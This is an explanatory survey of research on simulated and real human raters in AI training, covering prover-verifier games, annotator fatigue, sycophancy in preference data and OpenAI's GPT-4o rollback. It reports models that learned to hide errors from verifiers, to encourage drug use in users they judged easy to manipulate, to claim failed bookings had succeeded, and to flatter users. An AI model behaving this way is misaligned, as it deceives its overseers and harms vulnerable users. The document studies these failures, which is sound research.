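The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to see. In the first round, one of its solutions added 45 and 90 to get 110 and counted 150 minutes in three hours. A later solution calculates how much paint to buy for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It gets 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four instead of three, but the rest of its arithmetic is correct. GPT-4 rated short stretches of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, as one would expect if the errors were shrinking to a single bad step. Some late mistakes were still obvious, such as a solution that treats November as having 11 days.

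### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They dropped four contractors whose verdicts were no better than guesses, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements.

For comparison, they had also trained a prover rewarded only for correct final answers. It solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's solutions. With the helpful prover, the contractors became faster and more accurate each round. By the end, they did as well at judging its solutions as at judging the starting model's, although the helpful prover now solved considerably more problems. The contractors saw equal numbers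 of right and wrong solutions from each version, so the prover being right more often can't by itself explain their improvement.

The evidence about the sneaky prover is much weaker. The contractors caught fewer of its errors in later rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the data potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected it. Learning should have made the contractors better at judging later rounds, which would hide part of the decline, but fatigue could have caused the decline even if the solutions hadn't changed.

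The pilot also included a prover trained only to raise the verifier's score, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. Contractors' accuracy on its solutions did not change significantly between rounds. So the experiment gives good evidence that solutions a small model can check are easier for hurried people to check. It gives only weak evidence that solutions which fool a small model also fool hurried people, though this second claim matters more for research on misleading answers.

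The verifier was also trained on gold labels instead of human verdicts, so nothing in its training pushed it towards human mistakes. Its scores and the contractors' accuracy changed together over the rounds, but the verifier and the contractors could still have misjudged different solutions. A person may run out of time before reaching the bad step, while a small model processes every step but may fail to detect the error.

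### How weak the verifier should be

The method worked when the verifier was trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved many problems but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a tiny verifier can't check anything, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They also say poorly chosen training settings could be responsible.

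The workable range reflects which verifier sizes produced stable training and legible solutions. Nobody has matched a verifier's size to the error rate of people under a particular time limit, so a researcher who wants a model to imitate a person with 45 seconds to check a solution has little guidance on what size to choose.

The helpful prover's solutions were clearer but also less accurate, a tradeoff that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, against 80% for the prover trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver first trains for correctness, and a translator then rewrites each solution for the verifier while keeping the solver's answer.

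With small models from 2023 and 2024, Kim and Lee's solver reached 57.0% accuracy on school mathematics and their translator kept 56.9%, while their own version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They note that the prover in that version could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain some of the difference. The translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee ran no human study. A human study would be worth running because a translator that keeps the solver's answer has to write up a wrong answer 43% of the time, and nobody knows how many of those a person would accept.

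School mathematics is also an easy case, since most adults could check these solutions with enough time. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible but unconfirmed that people find such solutions harder to check as the problems get harder. They assembled correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and experts confirmed the correct ones and identified the errors in the others. Models differ enough at finding these flaws that a weaker one could verify a stronger one's work. Researchers can also use the experts' notes to check whether a simulated rater and a person overlook the same step, as well as whether they give the same verdict.

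### Random mistakes

Inconsistency is an easier human weakness to reproduce. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated raters from three OpenAI models with varied instructions. One rater was told to favor long answers and another to favor short ones. They measured inconsistency as how often a single verdict differed from the majority of three others. Crowdworkers differed 35% of the time, and a single GPT-4 prompt differed 10% of the time. The simulated raters differed 26% of the time, or 43% after the researchers flipped a quarter of their labels at random.

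This simulation was checked against people more thoroughly than most. The simulated and human rankings of eleven models, including several trained by different methods, had a correlation of 0.98. Crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated raters chose it 64% of the time. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%.

The noisy pool reproduced the policy's late decline under the crowdworkers' labels, but the simulation did not predict this decline independently. Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced the decline. The result does show that random errors can cause the decline.

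Random flips also can't reproduce a shared bias. If a judge prefers one answer with probability p, then after a quarter of its labels flip, it prefers that answer with probability

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

Suppose a model judge picks the working median program over the tidy broken one 90% of the time, and flipping some of its verdicts at random lowers that to 70%. The busy raters in that example picked the broken one 77% of the time, and no flip rate below one half would make the judge prefer the broken program. The simulation leaves out the errors people make when they skim under time pressure, which favor whatever looks good at a glance.

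The noise also hurt training. People preferred answers from the policy trained on the noisy pool to a reference model's answers 43% of the time, compared with 44% before any preference training. A policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50% of its comparisons, and one trained on the crowdworkers' ratings won 55%.

### Missing information and missing tools

Researchers can also weaken a judge by withholding information it needs. Wen and colleagues withheld the story, and Liang and colleagues withheld the product table in their shopping experiment. Withholding the table imitates a real human limit, because a customer in a chat usually hasn't used the product yet.

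An advantage of this kind of simulated rater over people is that a researcher can remove a single limit and leave everything else the same. When Liang and colleagues let the simulated customer see the likely outcome before rating, the average purchase score rose during training instead of falling. A separate model predicted the outcome without using what the chatbot said, so the chatbot couldn't improve its rating by raising false hopes. Their user study tested only the finished chatbots, so it did not establish that real customers would have given the same ratings as the simulated customer during training. A real customer might have distrusted a claim or looked it up.

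Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, withheld a tool. GPT-4o-mini judged arguments about school mathematics without a calculator, while some of the models advising it had one. They measured how much an adviser gains by being honest:

log(probability the judge gives the right answer after an argument for it) − log(probability it gives the wrong answer after an argument for that)

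If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to a truthful adviser's answer and 0.6 to a lying adviser's, the advantage of honesty is 0.29, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities. Advisers gained less from honesty when the judge could question a single adviser than when it answered alone and rewarded advisers for agreeing with it. The experiment used 100 questions and involved no people. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors, like the model judge, had no calculator, but they may have made mistakes on different calculations than a language model would.

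### Simulated users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated weaknesses that have more to do with feelings. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like chats, the users wanted encouragement for harmful habits and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. In travel-booking chats, the users disliked hearing about errors and could not see whether the booking tool had worked.

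The chatbot behaved almost entirely well at first, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged drug use and violence, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users easy to manipulate. Even when these people were 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

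Such a small group can matter because the training formula applies to each prompt separately. Suppose manipulable users rate harmful encouragement at 1 and good advice at 0.2, while everyone else rates them at 0 and 0.9. If 2% of users are manipulable, giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.886, and giving harmful encouragement only to the manipulable users raises it to 0.902. The average gain is small, but at the optimum, a policy that can recognise manipulable users treats them the same way whether they are 2% of users or half. A smaller share mainly gives the policy fewer examples to learn from.

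Automated checks did poorly here. Training often did not change scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were manipulable, the scores were the same as before training. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in the therapy chats. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

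No real users took part, because repeatedly deploying such a chatbot would be expensive and possibly unethical. The simulated users were also mostly Llama 3 8B, and their gullibility came from the researchers' instructions. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give similar ratings. They cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but the critique has weakened that evidence. Their argument is reasonable as a warning about what training could do, but it provides no estimate of how many people reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement, or how strongly.

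They also expect paid raters to be less exposed to this kind of targeting, because the policy usually has no information about who will rate its answer and so can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters.

### Telling a model to hurry

Telling a capable model that it has little time is the simplest way to imitate a hurried rater, but it does not seem to work. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) added urgent wording to questions in three tests. Nearly all the models wrote shorter answers, but their accuracy barely changed on the two easier tests. On the third, a difficult science test, five of six models became more accurate, one by 12%.

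*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) points out that haste can't affect models through the same mechanism as it affects people. People who must decide within four seconds whether someone has broken a rule rely less on the rule's exact wording than people who must wait 15 seconds. The language models in that study spend the same processing time on the question whether or not they are told to hurry. Limiting how long a model can reason would imitate haste better than telling it to rush, but the results would still need comparing with people's.

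Models can also outperform the people they are told to imitate. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), models imitated people who had listed about 17 correct words on average in one minute. The instructions included the number of words each person had produced, yet 12 of the 45 model set-ups produced well over that number. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found that models playing schoolchildren easily answered inference and vocabulary questions that real pupils found hard. Adding explicit limits on knowledge and mental load to the simulation brought its answers closer to the pupils' answers.

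A model that shows a human bias may exaggerate it. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) tested 14 models on five known illusions about how long things take. The models reproduced the direction of every effect that people showed, but usually exaggerated its size. Such exaggeration can greatly change the result of training. If people overrate some kind of answer by 0.3 points, training at β = 0.25 multiplies its weight by 3.3, but if the simulated rater overrates it by 0.6 points, training multiplies its weight by 11.

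Researchers have mostly simulated tiredness and mood by specifying the effects themselves. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates raters over two working days. Their mood varies between periods, and their fatigue rises after set numbers of labels, with values chosen from earlier literature. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for when a model may replace human raters, simulates raters with random noise, personal biases and shared biases. Such simulations are useful for testing statistical methods because the researcher knows the true errors. They can't show how a tired person judges a chatbot's answer, because the researcher has to assume that when building the simulation.

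### Comparing simulated people with real ones

Several studies from 2026 replaced simulated users with real people to see how much changes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop who needed help from an AI agent, and had 31 models play the same customers. For each measured habit, they calculated

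similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller frequency) / (sum of both frequencies)

so if people complained in 20% of conversations and a model in 5%, the similarity would be 40. They combined these figures with comparisons of task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best model scored 76.0.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, showed little real frustration, and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake. They also gave higher ratings than people did. A study of how anger or disappointment affects ratings would therefore miss much of what it was meant to examine if it used simulated customers. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

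A fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem, because simulations can either understate or overstate agents' success. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared agents' success with simulated users and with Americans. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded with 30.8% of real users. On tasks where they succeeded with simulated users about 60% of the time, they succeeded with only 39.0% of real users.

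*What Would GPT Click* (2026) found that large groups of real people, asked where they would click to complete a task, chose wrong places that the simulated participants rarely or never chose. A design team relying on the simulation would have thought its page clearer than it was. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that 24 simulators lacked some habits of real users in coding and writing tasks and showed others that real users didn't have. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary habits narrowed the gap between simulated and real behavior.

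Training a model on records of real people may help it imitate them more than instructions do. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), models with at most a billion parameters imitated customers well after such training, while GPT-4o-mini with instructions alone scored very low on realism. But the four models in Zhou and colleagues' study that had been specially trained to imitate people scored only 47 to 67. The records may need to come from the same kind of people doing the same task, in which case a researcher would have to collect human ratings before simulating them.

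### Ability and state of mind

These results suggest treating limits of ability differently from effects of mood, tiredness or social feeling. A hurried person and a small model both lack the resources to check a long argument. Both should therefore do better when a solution takes small, explicit steps, as Kirchner and colleagues found with the helpful prover. Missing information also limits both, because neither can check a table without seeing it.

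There is no comparable reason to expect a small model to become irritable, feel sorry for someone or want to please the person it is talking to. A model can write like a tired or flattered rater when told to, but its verdicts then depend on how the instructions describe that rater. For example, models told to play forum posters became much more likely to say that a reply had persuaded them, but no better at recognising the replies that had persuaded the real posters. A simulation of these states needs its own comparison with people who are in them.

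Even for haste, matching the overall error rate is too weak a test, because the model and the people may accept different wrong answers. Suppose people with plenty of time accept 20 of 200 wrong answers, and with 45 seconds they accept those 20 and another 30. A small verifier that accepts 50 matches the hurried people's false positive rate of 25%. But if its errors were unrelated to theirs, it would accept only seven or eight of the additional 30. A good imitation should accept most of those 30, and a larger or less restricted version of the same model should reject them. Kirchner and colleagues' main test used a single time limit, so it can't show which errors came from haste.

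A researcher could test a simulation of tiredness in the same way, using verdicts from the first and last hours of a long shift. The contractors in Kirchner and colleagues' main test can't supply such verdicts because each worked for at most four hours in total, a limit the researchers set partly to prevent fatigue.

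## Labelling records: fatigue, haste and a taste for agreement

Few companies publish records of how raters' verdicts change over a shift, so most evidence on fatigue comes from people who label tweets, images or conversations. The evidence on whether raters reward agreement is better, because several large collections of preference labels are public.

### Longer runs of the same label

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label while three students marked the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students, all native speakers, chose between positive, negative, neutral, mixed and indeterminate. They labelled a short training set, then seven batches of 500 tweets.

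Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training set to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, although the increase was clear for only two of the three students.

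Long runs suggest inattention because one tweet usually has nothing to do with the next. A student who reads each tweet has to keep switching labels, while one who has stopped reading closely can go on clicking "neutral". But chance also produces runs. If each label is independent of the last, then

average run length = 1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares)

The finished dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which would give an average run of 1.6 if the labels were in random order. The late runs were only slightly longer. A batch that was 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral would give 1.85, even if the student was fully attentive. Runs would also lengthen if related tweets appeared together, or if a student honestly began to count more borderline cases as neutral. Abdulmumin and colleagues did not compare the runs with such a baseline.

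Haste doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per label in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but they sped up most while agreement was still high. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time had similar energy and saw borderline cases similarly. They also point out that some later batches coincided with tests and the end of the semester, when the students spread the work over more days. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting together and talking, in which case they would have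 agreed whether or not they were right. The study shows that agreement can fall a long way in about two months, but it does not show that fatigue was the cause.

### Session length, time of day and pay

An earlier remark that annotators showed signs of fatigue after an hour has little support. Henley and Piorkowski (2024) made it in the conclusion of *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, which tested a labelling tool on ten employees of a technology company, but they gave no measurements of fatigue. Each session lasted about 75 minutes but contained only two 25-minute labelling tasks, so nobody labelled for a full hour. Every participant also completed more labels in the second task than in the first.

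In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) analysed far more data, from a professional platform's logs of 196,446 labelling tasks on one set of images and 16,000 on another. They found that fatigue within a shift was one of the main predictors of a worker disagreeing with the majority, along with ambiguous images and differences between workers. Counting disagreements would miss a mistake that most workers on a task made because they were tired, since theirs would be the majority answer and an alert worker who answered correctly would be counted as wrong.

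Over longer periods, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found almost no decline. They studied nine million image annotations by online workers, the busiest of whom had worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy in describing images fell from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end, and agreement with the majority in a checking task rose from 88.1% to 89.0%. The descriptions became slightly more repetitive.

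The two findings are compatible. Hata and colleagues followed each worker's whole time on a job, so averaging could have hidden a dip at the end of every session. Their workers could also stop whenever they felt tired, which a rater on a fixed shift may not be able to do.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) provides a rare direct measurement of fatigue in preference labelling. Fifteen professional annotators compared answers side by side, in three groups of five that each used a different method. The paper reports that quality declined significantly less over long sessions with its own method than with an ordinary choice between two answers. Annotators using the new method were also faster, taking 38 seconds per example compared with 45. With five people in each group, either difference could be due to which annotators were in each group.

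The evidence on time of day and pay comes from image tasks. In *SCOOTER* (2025), online workers judged whether pictures looked real or modified, and their ratings were mostly consistent from early morning to late night, with larger deviations in one experiment. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested 307 image annotators and found that clear rules and higher pay, a £3 accuracy bonus on top of £4.50, improved their performance. If pay affects preference labels in the same way, how a company pays its annotators could change what its reward model learns.

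### How long raters get

Some raters say they have too little time. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which a rater of Google's Gemini models said the limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, and sometimes more. In a survey of data workers by the American trade union CWA, more than half of those given an estimated time per task thought it was often too short for accurate work.

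Google told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models" (quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*). If so, hurried ratings would distort Google's measurements of its models but not their training.

A short labelling time is weak evidence of carelessness, because times vary widely between projects and between people doing the same task. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute on average for each preference judgement, whereas annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed about seven minutes to compare two long answers. Seven people compared pairs of stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept one very fast participant's verdicts, partly because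 that person had training in rapid reading.

Raters also contradict themselves for no obvious reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. This ordinary inconsistency makes any effect of fatigue on preference labels harder to detect.

### If strain shifts many raters the same way

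Inconsistency of that kind mostly averages out, but a shift that many raters share does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that distressing material, heavy workloads and insecure contracts could cause such a shift. They present this as a hypothesis. If s stands for a rater's state while judging, the preference that the reward model learns is the average over all the states in the data:

P(A preferred to B) = average over s of P(A preferred to B, in state s)

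In the simplest case, a fraction f of the ratings come from raters under strain, and strain changes the chance of preferring A by δ, from p₀ to p₀ + δ. The average is then

P(A preferred to B) = p₀ + f × δ

Suppose a bereaved user writes to a chatbot. Answer A only comforts, while answer B also suggests what to do next. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, raters would normally split evenly, but strain raises the preference for A by 15 points in a fifth of the ratings. The reward model then learns that raters prefer A 53% of the time. Checking it against more ratings from the same workforce would not reveal this shift, because those ratings would contain it too.

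Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also make correlated judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is group size and ρ is the correlation within each group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't make it larger.

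They make five predictions:

- Raters increasingly prefer unconditional validation as their exposure to distressing content accumulates.
- Affected models show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
- When a user is in distress, affected models validate more and redirect less towards practical help.
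- On prompts where a model might either refuse for safety reasons or offer support, affected models lean towards support.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires companies' private records. The others are about finished models, and a company could produce much the same pattern by deliberately training a chatbot to be warm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited, and that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. No published record appears to link raters' fatigue or strain to the behavior of a model trained on their labels.

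A company that knows which raters had been working on distressing material could easily test the first step by comparing them with other raters. If strain moved preferences from 50% to 65%, about 170 independent judgements from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Detecting a smaller shift would take many more judgements, especially if the raters' judgements were correlated.

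### Preference data that favored agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether crowdworkers prefer answers that agree with the user, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' preferences. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer the crowdworker had chosen. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same collection.

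No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception. They asked crowdworkers to choose between a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. For the most plausible misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on human preferences, scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The crowdworkers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from missing knowledge than from enjoying flattery.

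Agreeing with a user is only a fault when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a model grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied it to HH-RLHF, to the Chatbot Arena votes and to Community Alignment, a newer collection with raters in five countries. The gap in this table is how much more often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one:

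| Collection | Overall gap | Pairs equally agreeable | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | 39.6% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 51.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 69.8% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the collection that Sharma and colleagues used, raters favored agreement much more when the user had a fact right than when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement more when the claim was invalid. This may be partly because Arena voters are real users, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers played the part of users. But the collections also differ in their models and instructions, and the two kinds of claim differ in subject as well as validity.

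Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, but training could amplify it. When the two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair differed in agreeableness, voters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score difference of 0.36, which at β = 0.25 multiplies the odds of the more agreeable answer by about four. The researchers didn't train a model on these labels, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

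The preference for agreement also depends on the kind of agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice and found that preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used less direct language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) also question how much of models' sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they ran three tests of sycophancy on three open model families after each stage of training. Before preference training, every model's score was already at least 92% of what it would be afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

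These results don't rule out weaknesses in human raters, because the labels in preference training may come from a model. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons for Tülu 3, one of the three families. Tülu 3's scores are therefore better evidence of GPT-4o's preferences than of people's.

### Agreement and drift in model judges

A model judge's instructions can make it favor agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring criteria for 20 values they had selected as likely to favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model against a judge using each set of criteria, and again against a judge instructed to reward the opposite.

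After 1,000 steps, the models trained for these values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained for the opposite values. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. For 20 values picked at random, the direction varied. The effect is modest, but it means that replacing people with a model doesn't remove the reward for agreement if the model's instructions reintroduce it.

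Fatigue doesn't affect a model judge across separate calls, because each call starts from the same model and instructions. The judge's scores can still change over months if someone updates the model or rewrites the scoring prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) reproduces both kinds of change to test ways of detecting them.

Within a single call, earlier text can affect later verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that checked an answer against one criterion at a time with judges that checked many criteria together. Checking them together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to mark a criterion as met. This leniency was greatest for criteria early and in the middle of the list and smallest near the end, which one would not expect from something like tiredness.

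Models can also produce something like the students' runs of identical labels. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model assessed several solutions at once to find the first mistake in each. It sometimes gave misleadingly high scores to labellings that put the mistake at the same step in every solution, regardless of where the mistakes were. The researchers attribute this to the model learning from the labels already in its input, so that each repetition leads it to rate another as more likely.

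Scores can carry over in a similar way. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) finds that an earlier score left in a judge's input makes its next score less independent, for example when the judge sees a revised answer along with the old score. A developer can avoid this by starting each call without earlier verdicts. But a policy trained on such calls can't learn habits that only tired raters reward, so a researcher couldn't use them to find out whether rater fatigue over a long shift affects what a model learns.

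## Deployed systems: what users rewarded and what automated tests missed

Once a chatbot is in use, a company can train it on ratings from users instead of hiring people to rate it. Users vote for the better of two replies, or click a thumb up or a thumb down under a single reply. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on such clicks. Four days later the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear.

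### The GPT-4o update

The longer of OpenAI's two accounts of what happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into one update. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, for example on correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weights on these signals shape the model. The April update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

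Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which are automatic tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those who got the new version seemed to like it. Staff who know the company's models well then spent time talking to it. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but a few said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

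OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a vague unease about the update, and it released the update because trial users had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Besides flattering people, the new model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

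The company said the release was the wrong decision. It said behavior problems could now block a launch even if testers' impressions were the only evidence, and that it was adding tests for sycophancy. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known faults.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

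There is little reason to doubt OpenAI's account of what it added to the training, what its tests showed and why it went ahead, since it knows these things directly. The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. OpenAI first wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model became disingenuous as a result. Three days later it gave a more cautious "early assessment" that several of the changes might have contributed. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence that it did so generally.

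The direct test would be to retrain the same update without the thumbs reward. OpenAI did not publish such a test, or any figures from its evaluations or the A/B test.

Still, the explanation fits the theory of how training responds to a score. Suppose the main reward prefers a candid reply to a flattering one by 0.3 points, and each of three changes moves the total by 0.12 points towards flattery. If the starting model gives either reply half the time, training at β = 0.1 produces these results:

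| Changes included | Candid reply's lead | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5% |
| One | 0.18 | 14% |
| Two | 0.06 | 35% |
| All three | −0.06 | 65% |

An engineer who tested each change separately would see flattery rise to 14% at most, and might accept that in exchange for some other benefit. The numbers are invented, and the effects of real changes may not add up so neatly, but this is one way that changes that each looked good could have combined to produce a bad model.

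### Would a model judge have noticed?

Experts felt uneasy about the model but did not identify the sycophancy, so this is not quite a case of people noticing what automated tests had missed. OpenAI suspects that feedback from ordinary users contributed to the problem, and users in the A/B test approved of the outcome. The automated tests had little chance of finding the problem because none of the tests in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the process.

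A model judge instructed to look for sycophancy might well have caught it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked such a judge against human raters and used it to measure how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed a user's actions. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a collection of statements about lying, forgery and other harmful behavior.

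The judge would have needed the right instructions, however. Most earlier tests of sycophancy checked whether a model agrees with a false statement. Cheng and colleagues point out that a user may write "I think I did something wrong" and be told that they did what was right for them. This reply flatters the user by disagreeing with them, so a test of agreement would not count it as sycophantic. Williams and colleagues also found that chatbots trained with simulated users became manipulative, while their scores on standard sycophancy tests often stayed the same.

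### Better ratings for worse advice

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 Americans, on what sycophantic advice does to people and how they rate it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot, over eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot to be sycophantic for some participants and not for others. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on ratings from 1 to 7:

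| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone of reply varied | Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who got sycophantic replies also trusted the chatbot more, and often described it as objective, fair or honest. The researchers had some participants write to the other person in the quarrel. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

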